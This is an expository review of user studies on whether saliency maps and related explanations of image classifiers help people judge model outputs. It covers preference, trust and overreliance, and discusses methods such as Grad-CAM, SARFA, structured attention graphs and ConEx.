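People can like a saliency map and trust the model more after seeing it, yet become worse at spotting the model's mistakes. Researchers can measure liking by asking people which map they prefer, and trust by asking how dependable they find the model. To measure correct reliance, researchers have to observe whether people accept the model's right outputs and reject its wrong ones.

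### Which maps people prefer

Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, asked 300 online workers to compare explanations of a classifier that sorted photographs into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars. Each worker saw two of six kinds of explanation. Three were saliency maps, made with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (a method that divides credit for the output among parts of the image). The other three each showed a related training image.

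Workers first studied five photographs with the model's answers. They then predicted its answers for five new ones, with both explanations in view, and finally chose the explanation they found more understandable and the one they preferred. The results for the saliency maps were:

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen as more understandable | 59 | 50 | 36 |
| Times preferred | 59 | 45 | 47 |
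| Correct predictions by those who preferred it | 47% | 50% | 53% |

None of the differences in preference was significant. The paper reports that 75 workers saw each explanation, but its design implies 100, which would make LIME's 50 choices an even split. Only about 20 workers compared Grad-CAM directly with LIME, and each map's total also depends on how often workers chose it over the other explanations.

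The model labelled about half of the photographs correctly, so a worker predicting its labels would have scored about 50 percent by ignoring the explanations and naming the object. Workers who preferred a saliency map scored about the same. Those who preferred the training image chosen by Khadivpour and colleagues' own method scored 84 percent, but that image also showed which class the model had picked.

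Clinicians have shown a clearer preference for Grad-CAM. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 clinicians, including eight radiologists, about maps for classifiers that detected pneumonia and COVID-19. Nineteen preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. Some worried that LIME's greyed-out areas would hide important details. But 13 thought Grad-CAM's colours made the scans harder to read, and only three disagreed.

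In the same survey, 11 clinicians said the maps had increased their trust in diagnostic AI, 12 were unsure and three reported no change. The question covered both kinds of map together, so the answers can't show whether Grad-CAM increased trust more than LIME did. The clinicians made no diagnoses, so the survey also can't show whether any extra trust was justified.

### Why a ranking and a trust scale can disagree

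A ranking forces people to choose a winner even if they see little difference, and it doesn't record how large the difference is. Suppose that the 19 clinicians would have rated Grad-CAM half a point above LIME on a five-point scale, and the other six would have done the reverse. The average difference would be only

$$\frac{19 \times 0.5 - 6 \times 0.5}{25} = 0.26$$

Kares and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between three kinds of map, but their results do not rule out a gap as large as 19 to 6, so the vote is compatible with their finding.

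The two measures can also have different subjects, since a ranking usually concerns the maps, while a trust scale can concern the model behind them. On one such scale, people rate how well each of eight words, such as "reliable", "consistent" and "skilled", describes the AI. Averaging the ratings reduces the influence of any one word that a participant interprets unusually. Kares and colleagues also showed each person only one kind of map, so participants couldn't compare kinds, whereas a side-by-side ranking makes small differences in appearance easy to notice.

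### Ratings that rise with detail

In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, tested whether people value more complex explanations. Their 280 participants rated written explanations of a model that predicted credit risk from tables of customer data. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three features, such as the size or duration of the loan, and took one of three forms:

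- A **plain explanation** listed the most important features, as found by LIME.
- A **counterfactual explanation** described a change to the customer's data that would have altered the prediction.
- A **complex counterfactual explanation** added a second change, so that the prediction stayed the same.

Participants rated explanations with two or three features as understandable over 80 percent of the time, compared with under 75 percent for those with one. Explanations with two features scored slightly higher than those with three. Participants rated the level of detail as sufficient about 35 percent of the time with one feature, 50 percent with two and 60 percent with three. Considering both the number of features and the form of the explanation, Liedeker and colleagues conclude that perceived value peaks at medium complexity, though they call the results preliminary.

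The peak probably doesn't carry over to images. Plain explanations are the closest match to saliency maps, because both show which inputs mattered, and they became steadily more understandable as features were added. The complex counterfactuals were the ones that became less understandable. Three named features also give far less detail than a map that scores thousands of pixels, and readers don't have to work out what a named feature is. The finding that people can consider an explanation too short may carry over, so a map with a single patch could seem inadequate even if it is easy to read.

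These ratings don't show whether anyone understood the credit model, which was right only 67 percent of the time. For visual tasks, *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI* raises the concern that too much explanation could overload people and lead them to trust an AI inappropriately.

### Accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested reliance directly. They showed 320 people photographs, each with the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence in that label. Participants decided whether each label was right. About half judged varied photographs from ImageNet, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

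One group in each half saw no explanation, and each of the others saw one of four kinds. Two were saliency maps of the classifier, one from Grad-CAM and one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small areas that produce the highest score for the label. The third was a map of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate network that did not use the classifier's decision. The fourth was a set of three similar training photographs with the predicted label.

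A third of the test images had the right label, and a third were ordinary photographs with the wrong one. The rest were adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The first two columns give accuracy on all three types. For the last column, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often people accepted the labels of unaltered dog photographs:

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs | Labels accepted, unaltered dogs |
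|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 69.1% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| Three training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 73.4% |

On ImageNet, people's scores did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map, so they did about as well with a map unrelated to the classifier as with Grad-CAM. On dog images, people who saw Extremal Perturbation or the training photographs did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. No group did well on dogs, where someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent because two thirds of the labels were wrong.

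At least some of this acceptance was overreliance. Half of the labels on the unaltered dog photographs were right, and people who saw Extremal Perturbation accepted 73.3 percent of all the labels. Even if they accepted every right label, they must also have accepted at least 47 percent of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives a minimum of 33 percent for people who saw no explanation. On the adversarial dogs, seeing any explanation tended to make people more likely to accept the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues note that the maps often marked a broad part of the dog's body without picking out a feature that distinguished the breed.

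Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Their experiment can't show whether noisier maps would increase or reduce overreliance. It does show that people can still accept many wrong labels when the maps are clean enough to pass this selection.

### Why agreeing more can look like an improvement

Whether a map appears to help depends partly on how often the model is right. Let $p$ be the share of right outputs, $a_R$ the share of those that people accept, and $a_W$ the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Their accuracy is

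$$p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

Now suppose that a map makes people more agreeable without helping them tell right from wrong, so that both acceptance rates rise by $\delta$. Accuracy then changes by

$$p\,\delta - (1-p)\,\delta = (2p-1)\,\delta$$

If the model is right 80 percent of the time and people agree with both its correct and its wrong outputs 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy improves by 6 points. If the model is right only a third of the time, as in the full test set, the same increase lowers their accuracy by about 3 points. A study with a very accurate model can therefore report a benefit that comes entirely from people agreeing with the model more often.

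This may be why the training photographs did badly on dogs in the full test but well when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. People with training photographs then scored 82.9 percent. The classifier alone, accepting any label above a fixed confidence level, scored 81.1 percent. People who saw only the confidence score or a heatmap did worse than the classifier alone. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people knew the objects better, accuracy rose from 84.8 percent with confidence scores alone to as much as 88.8 percent with a heatmap.

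### Wrong outputs that look convincing

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately. For each combination of task and explanation, 50 online workers saw one prediction at a time and judged from the explanation whether it was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that the workers could not check the label against the photograph.

They tested Grad-CAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays that evidence as a heatmap. These are the shares of predictions that people believed:

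| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, bird species | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions in every case. With Grad-CAM on birds, they were only 5 percentage points more likely to believe a right prediction than a wrong one. Faithful heatmaps can have the same problem. BagNet's heatmaps show the values that the classifier adds up to reach its answer, yet on ImageNet they barely helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

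Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already expects. They had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Their results therefore show that the maps did not stop people from accepting wrong predictions. They don't show that the maps made those predictions more convincing, since some people may agree with a computer by default.

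In a second task, participants could not agree with the classifier by default. They saw maps for four possible classes and picked the correct class. With Grad-CAM on birds, they were correct 71.2 percent of the time when the classifier was right but 26.4 percent when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. For these wrong predictions, the maps were more helpful for identifying the class the classifier had chosen, which participants could do 53.6 percent of the time.

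Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. These averages cover all the methods in the study, including some that compare parts of an image with training examples. Participants rated their own understanding at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and 3.5 once they saw their scores.

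### More interpretable maps and more trust

In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) studied how a map's interpretability affects trust. They used an easy task, judging from a picture whether a body was obese, and a harder one, judging whether a face was drowsy. They trained different classifiers to produce Grad-CAM maps that people would find more or less interpretable. For example, removing the backgrounds from the training images stopped a classifier from relying on irrelevant details around the edges.

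In a first experiment, 129 people rated how well they could interpret the AI's decision from each map. The researchers kept the 50 highest-rated maps from the more interpretable classifier and the 50 lowest-rated from the other. In the main experiment, 209 people judged 50 images each and rated their trust after every ten. Some decided whether to accept the AI's answer, and others decided in advance whether to leave the judgement to it.

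For people who accepted or rejected answers in the drowsiness task, seeing any map lowered trust, but higher interpretability raised it. These two effects belong together. If $D$ is 1 when a map is present and $I$ is its interpretability rating, the map changes trust by

$$b_D D + b_I I, \qquad b_D < 0,\; b_I > 0$$

The analysis set both $D$ and $I$ to zero when there was no map. A map therefore raises trust only if its interpretability rating exceeds $|b_D|/b_I$, and a map rated below that lowers trust. In the obesity task, where people could easily judge the AI's answers for themselves, interpretability had no comparable effect on acceptance or on the trust that contributed to it.

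In the drowsiness task, participants who trusted the AI more, rating it as more reliable and competent, were less likely to accept its answers or leave the judgement to it, after controlling for other factors. Maehigashi and colleagues had told participants that the AI learned from their answers, and they suggest that those who thought highly of it may have wanted to teach it more.

This experiment doesn't establish that interpretable maps increase agreement whether or not the model is right, because the analysis didn't separate agreement with right answers from agreement with wrong ones. It is sometimes taken as evidence for that claim anyway. The evidence on trust is also limited, because the analysis seems to have treated each person's five sets of ratings as independent, giving over 1,000 data points from 209 people. The maps also came from different classifiers, so the results can't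 show what would happen if a designer redrew the same scores more clearly.

Biessmann and Refiano (2019) argue in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* that people follow intuitive explanations without much thought, and that quickly following a wrong prediction is a clear sign of too much trust. In their experiment, 62 people each saw 300 partly hidden photographs of happy or angry faces. A saliency map determined which pixels were visible, starting with the top 5 percent and increasing to 60 percent. Participants chose an emotion or answered "I don't know".

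With 6 to 15 percent of the pixels visible, people were almost twice as likely to name an emotion with Guided Backpropagation as with plain gradients. Both sets of maps came from the same classifier, which labeled only 59 percent of the faces correctly, so the extra confidence did not come from a better model. Being willing to name an emotion is different from agreeing with a wrong prediction, but it is a condition for the kind of overreliance that Biessmann and Refiano describe.

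### Clean maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that the clarity of Guided Backpropagation maps is a poor reason to trust them. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and recomputed the maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change drastically. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which have no real connection to the images, and compared the resulting maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

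Guided Backpropagation kept producing crisp outlines of the object after researchers randomised the weights in the network's later layers. Those outlines come largely from edges in the photograph, so a viewer could find them clear and convincing even though the network could no longer recognise objects. Grad-CAM passed this test, and Nguyen and colleagues cite that result when explaining why they chose it.

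Changing when the model's weights change is only a minimum requirement for a saliency map. A map that meets it can still misrepresent the trained network or fail to help people. Grad-CAM meets the requirement, but people's accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same with it as with the object map, which ignored the classifier's decision.

### When a clear map exposes an error

Defenders of clear maps reply that clarity can also reduce trust when it should be reduced, by showing that a classifier relies on the background. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that maps may help people find such faults. The best support for this comes from the husky task by Colin and colleagues.

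That benefit applies more to judging the model as a whole than any single output. If the map for a photo of a wolf highlights the snow, the classifier may fail on a wolf in a meadow, even though it labelled this photo correctly. Someone who rejects every output whose map highlights the background will reject some correct ones.

A clear map is also little help when the classifier uses the right part of the image but gives the wrong label. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, another brightly coloured bird. Their Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong, and a highlighted patch over this bird would be consistent with either label. Three training photographs of lorikeets gave people a reason to reject the label, because lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern that this bird lacked.

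## What 68 user studies show about display, task and added information

Saliency maps help people in some experiments but have no effect or even do harm in others. To find out why, Müller compared 68 user studies from 52 publications, collected in a search in February 2024. The review included only studies that used maps of a real neural network for images and measured how well people performed a task. Müller left out ratings of trust, usability and understandability because people often rate an explanation highly without performing any better.

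The published percentages correspond to these numbers of studies:

| Comparison | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Maps against no maps | 47 | No effect in 33, benefit in 26, harm in 14 |
| Different versions of a map | 38 | Difference in 18, no difference in 9, not compared in 11 |
| Plain maps against extended maps or other explanations | 25 | Plain maps worse in 19, better in 4, equal or mixed in 2 |

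The results in the first row add up to more than 47 because one study can report several outcomes. A study where maps helped overall but did harm in one condition counts as both a benefit and a harm. For this reason, Müller warns against reading much into the percentages.

Counting null results is also a poor way to judge the size of an effect. Suppose a clearer map improves scores by 0.3 standard deviations. A study with 30 people in each of two groups would detect this only about one time in five, so most such studies would report no effect. Müller set no minimum sample size or quality standard, and only 36 of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

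### Why the task mattered most

Müller separates tasks about the classifier, such as predicting its answer, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird. Maps helped more often with tasks about the classifier, and most consistently when people had to find out that the classifier relied on something it shouldn't. Results varied even when the task was the same. Colin and colleagues always asked people to predict the classifier's answer, and maps helped with huskies and leaves but not with foxes.

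Maps rarely helped people classify images, whether the images were easy or hard, except when they were used for teaching. In two studies, learners saw maps as feedback while they practised telling similar categories apart, and they did better on a later test without maps. Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that maps made doctors who graded retinal scans more accurate when the disease was present but less accurate when the eye was healthy.

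The effect of saliency maps also depended on whether the classifier was right. In tasks about the classifier, maps tended to help when it was wrong, because they could show that it had focused on the wrong part of the image. Maps helped with tasks about the image only when the classifier was right, because they then pointed to useful evidence.

Müller argues that saliency maps help when a task mainly requires knowing where to look, because a map shows location. This explanation fits the results well, but Müller worked out what each task required after collecting the studies, and individual studies rarely compared tasks. The task categories are also debatable. Müller classifies deciding whether a label matches a visible piece of an image as a task about the image, and accepting or rejecting a classifier's label as a task about the classifier, but acknowledges that the two tasks have the same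 structure.

### How little evidence there is on display

Müller concludes that the choice of attribution method, the quality of the map and its display had surprisingly little impact. In the table, 18 of the 27 studies that compared versions of a map found a difference, which seems to contradict this. But in seven of those 18, people had to recognise an image from the marked parts alone, so the method decided what they could see. Of the other 20 studies, 11 found a difference and nine did not.

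Only two of the 68 studies deliberately varied how the map looked while keeping the attribution method the same. One was the fracture experiment by Famiglini and colleagues, which also changed the network layer. In the other, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that people predicted a classifier's output equally well whether a heatmap or blurring marked the important areas. The comparison of masks, contour lines and heatmaps by Zhao and colleagues is not among the 68, probably because its participants judged the maps themselves, a type of task Müller excluded. "Little impact" is therefore a fair description of the findings, but researchers have hardly studied the effect of display alone.

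Studies of map quality have a related problem. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate the ages of faces, and distorted maps did no more harm than normal ones. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but struggled to judge age from wrinkles. A better or more clearly drawn map will make little difference if it can't help with the hard part of a task.

Results can be very different when people need to know where something is. In Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeldt (2024), people looking for faults in a visual inspection task did worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation. The review leaves this study out because its explanations were simulated. The study's result suggests that researchers should test displays on tasks like this one before concluding that display is unimportant.

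### Too many marks and too few

Chess puzzles are another task in which it helps to know where to look. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, explained the moves of the chess program Stockfish by removing one piece at a time and recalculating the value of every legal move. Their method, SARFA, gives a piece a high score only if the chosen move in particular depends on it:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

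$\Delta p$ is how far the chosen move's value, relative to all the moves, falls when the piece is removed. $D$ measures how much the removal changes the relative values of the other moves. The score $S$ is high only if $\Delta p$ is large and $D$ is small.

These invented numbers show the effect:

| Piece removed | $\Delta p$ | $D$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight that protects the moving piece | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
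| Queen that is equally useful for every move | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Pawn that blocks a different good move | 0.30 | 9 | 0.15 |

A method that measured only how much the position worsened would mark the queen, because losing a queen always makes the position much worse. Two earlier methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, marked an uninvolved queen in one of the paper's examples.

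Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 experienced players, with ratings of 1600 to 2000 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods:

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

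The maps by Greydanus and colleagues marked several pieces that had nothing to do with the tactic, and players found them confusing. The maps by Iyer and colleagues marked only a few pieces. The paper's text describes these maps as marginally better than no map, but its figures show that players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with them as without a map.

So the sparsest maps did the most harm. A player who sees only two marked pieces may stop considering the third piece that makes the move work. Cluttered maps also did harm, but they showed players more of the evidence they needed.

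The maps in this comparison differed in which pieces they marked as well as how many, and Puri and colleagues report no statistical tests. Each map also explained Stockfish's move, which in a puzzle is normally the solution, so a good map was a strong hint. The result is evidence that marks can help or mislead players searching for a move, but not evidence that players learned how Stockfish works.

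### Several maps in one graph

If leaving out relevant evidence does so much harm, adding information may be better than removing it. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *One Explanation is Not Enough* that a single map is often incomplete because a classifier can recognise the same object in several ways.

An invented goldfinch shows the problem. Suppose that a classifier recognises the bird under this condition:

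$$(\text{head and wing}) \quad \text{or} \quad (\text{tail and belly})$$

The four parts play interchangeable roles, so any attribution method that treats them alike must give them equal scores. If someone covers most of the bird, leaving the head and wing visible is enough for the classifier, but leaving the head and tail visible is not, even though both pairs have the same total score. No threshold or colour scale can show this difference, because the map doesn't contain it.

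Shitole and colleagues searched for such combinations directly. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and looked for small sets of patches that gave the classifier at least 90 percent of its original confidence, but would fall below that level if any patch were removed. For about 80 percent of the 50,000 photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. It is less clear how often a photograph has several separate sets, because two of their tables are hard to reconcile. One gives an average of 1.87 sets without shared patches, but the other shows only one set for 79 percent of photographs.

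Their display, a **structured attention graph**, starts with up to three of these sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows versions of the picture with one more patch removed, each with the classifier's confidence. A large drop in confidence from one version to the next means that the missing patch mattered in that combination. To avoid clutter, the graph stops branching when confidence falls below 40 percent.

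To test it, the researchers divided 60 engineering students into three groups. For each of ten photographs, the students saw two partly covered versions and chose the one that would get the higher confidence. They answered once without an explanation and again with a graph or a saliency map from Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a method that searches for the areas that most affect the output. With the explanations, the average scores were:

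| | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS map | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM map | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 5, so the ordinary maps barely helped. Students with the graph did significantly better than those with any of the ordinary maps (p < 0.0001). They were also more confident when right than when wrong, while the other groups were about equally confident either way. The graph took longer to read.

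### Why more information can be easier to use

The students with graphs had far more to look at than those with heatmaps, yet they answered more accurately. One reason is that the graph showed how the classifier reacted to many missing patches, in pictures arranged so that neighbours differed by only one patch. Students with a heatmap had to imagine how the classifier would react to a missing patch.

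The other reason is that the students didn't have to read the whole graph. When they clicked on one of the two answers, the display highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. Shitole and colleagues tested this feature with 40 more students. Half had the graph but couldn't click on the answers, and the rest could click but saw only the starting sets, without the branches below. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students who had the full version.

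Clicking only highlights what is already on the screen and adds no information about the classifier, so its benefit must come from helping people find what they need. Students also took longer without it. Removing the branches took away information and made the display quicker to read, but accuracy fell. A display can therefore be easy to read yet contain too little to answer the question, and a fuller display becomes more usable when people can pick out the relevant part. Even without clicking, students did better with the graph than with either saliency map.

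The size of the graph's advantage over heatmaps probably depends on the test. Students had to compare versions of a photograph with patches missing, and the graph was made of such versions. The exact combinations in the questions were new, but the graph was still much closer to the task than a heatmap was. It also introduced confidence values, multiple explanations, a new layout and interaction all at once. A fairer test of the graph's organisation would give another group the same pictures and confidence values in random order.

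Müller's review raises a similar concern about the 19 studies in which plain saliency maps performed worse. Many of these studies introduced a new kind of explanation and used a comparison chosen to show its strengths.

### Naming what a region shows

Another kind of added information describes what the classifier detected in a marked area, for example by showing similar image details from other photographs. This addresses the complaint by Colin and colleagues that maps show where a classifier looks but not what it detects there. Müller writes that this information helped more than plain maps in every study that tried it, but the review's table lists an exception. In that case, the information did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar classes, the kind of problem on which maps alone had failed.

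Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, link the marked areas to named concepts, such as the yellow beak of a hornbill. Their system works in four main steps:

1. A language model lists visible features of each class, and a segmentation system finds them in photographs. The system keeps features that are common enough and that cover enough of the object.
2. For each remaining concept, it averages the classifier's internal activations over 100 image segments that show the concept and subtracts the average over 100 segments that show other concepts. The difference represents the concept inside the classifier.
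3. It marks where a new photograph activates that pattern and combines the result with scores from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, so that an area stands out only if it both matches the concept and contributed to the label.
4. It blacks out each concept's area and weights the concept by how far the label's probability drops.

If $p$ is the probability before and $p'$ the probability after, the weight is essentially

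$$w = \frac{p - p'}{p}$$

If hiding the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak's weight is 0.25. The final map is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by its weight.

In the user study, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class, each illustrated by examples. They also said which concepts they could recognise. ConEx competed with two other systems that discover concepts automatically:

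| | Correct matches | Concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

The differences between ConEx and the other systems were significant. People could select up to three candidates, so the chance level may be well above 20 percent. People also described ConEx's concepts more consistently in their own words.

The study shows that some concept displays are easier to recognise than others. It doesn't show that concepts are better than a plain saliency map, because no group saw a plain map and no participant had to predict the classifier's output. Elisha and colleagues also compared ConEx with plain maps in automated tests of faithfulness, which involved no viewers, and it scored higher than Grad-CAM and seven other methods.

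The first step can also hide a classifier's reliance on the background. Because the system favours concepts that cover the object, it would probably discard snow as a concept for "wolf", even if the classifier relied on it. The paper presents grounding in meaningful concepts as a possible way to reduce the influence of accidental background patterns, but leaving these patterns out of the explanation is a serious problem for anyone trying to find them. Like SketchXplain's sketches, a tidy set of named parts can make a classifier look more sensible than it is.

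### Regions still need explaining

Saliency maps can puzzle people even when their regions are easy to recognise. In *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*, Schoop, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict whether people would think they could tap an element on a phone screen. They explained its predictions with XRAI heatmaps, using the boundaries of the buttons, icons and text fields instead of segmenting the screenshot automatically, so every region was an object that designers work with daily.

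Fourteen professional designers viewed six screens, one of them as an introduction, and 13 of them gave written comments. Two found the heatmap useful, while four found it confusing or wanted better instructions. One wrote that it "definitely needs some mental shift to understand". At least five praised another part of the explanation, which showed similar screen elements that the network classified as tappable or not tappable.

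A bright region marks something that influenced the prediction about a *different, selected* element. The main difficulty is that a viewer could easily take the region for something people can tap. Text beside a button may be bright because it makes the button look tappable, even though tapping the text does nothing. Schoop and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps take practice to use well. Some designers also wanted to know why an element had influenced the prediction, and changing its outline or colour would not show them that.

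The numbers come from open comments, so the other seven designers may have had no strong view of the heatmap. Nobody measured whether the heatmap led to better designs. But the designers had an average of 11 years' experience in visual design and were looking at clean regions in a familiar kind of image. If several of them needed guidance, people who make saliency maps can't assume that users will understand regions without it.

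### Matching the map to the question

A map can also confuse people because it addresses a different question from the one they have in mind. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort these questions in two ways. The first is whether the question is why the classifier chose "husky" at all, or why it chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". The second, which they call granularity, is whether the question is about a specific class, such as huskies, or a broad group, such as dogs. Granularity in this sense is unrelated to whether the map scores pixels or regions. For example, fur texture may help explain why the classifier chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but be irrelevant to why it chose a dog rather than a cat.

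The choice of question can simplify a map in a way that a threshold can't. One way to compare two classes is to subtract the scores for one from the scores for the other, as in this invented example:

| Part of the dog | Score for "husky" | Score for "shih-tzu" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fur | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Eyes | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

A display of only the part of the image that scores highest for "husky" would show the muzzle, which doesn't help distinguish the two breeds. The difference map is also simpler than the full map, but it leaves out the muzzle and keeps the fur and eyes, which do help.

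Elisha and colleagues propose four automated measures for such maps. For each, they hide the highest-scoring 10 to 90 percent of the image, in steps of 10, and record how the classifier's probabilities change. For example, to test an explanation of "car" rather than "truck", they check whether hiding the marked areas lowers the probabilities of the car classes and raises those of the truck classes.

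The researchers tested ten methods across four networks. Scores were generally higher for questions about groups than about single classes, so the researchers suggest that groups are easier to explain faithfully. But the measures use different formulas, so a higher score on one than on another is weak evidence for this. The measures also assess the effect on the classifier, not on a viewer, so whether people understand a model better when the map fits their question remains to be tested. A difference map might also mislead anyone who took it for an ordinary one. In the example, such a viewer would conclude that the muzzle played no part in the label "husky", although the muzzle had the highest score.
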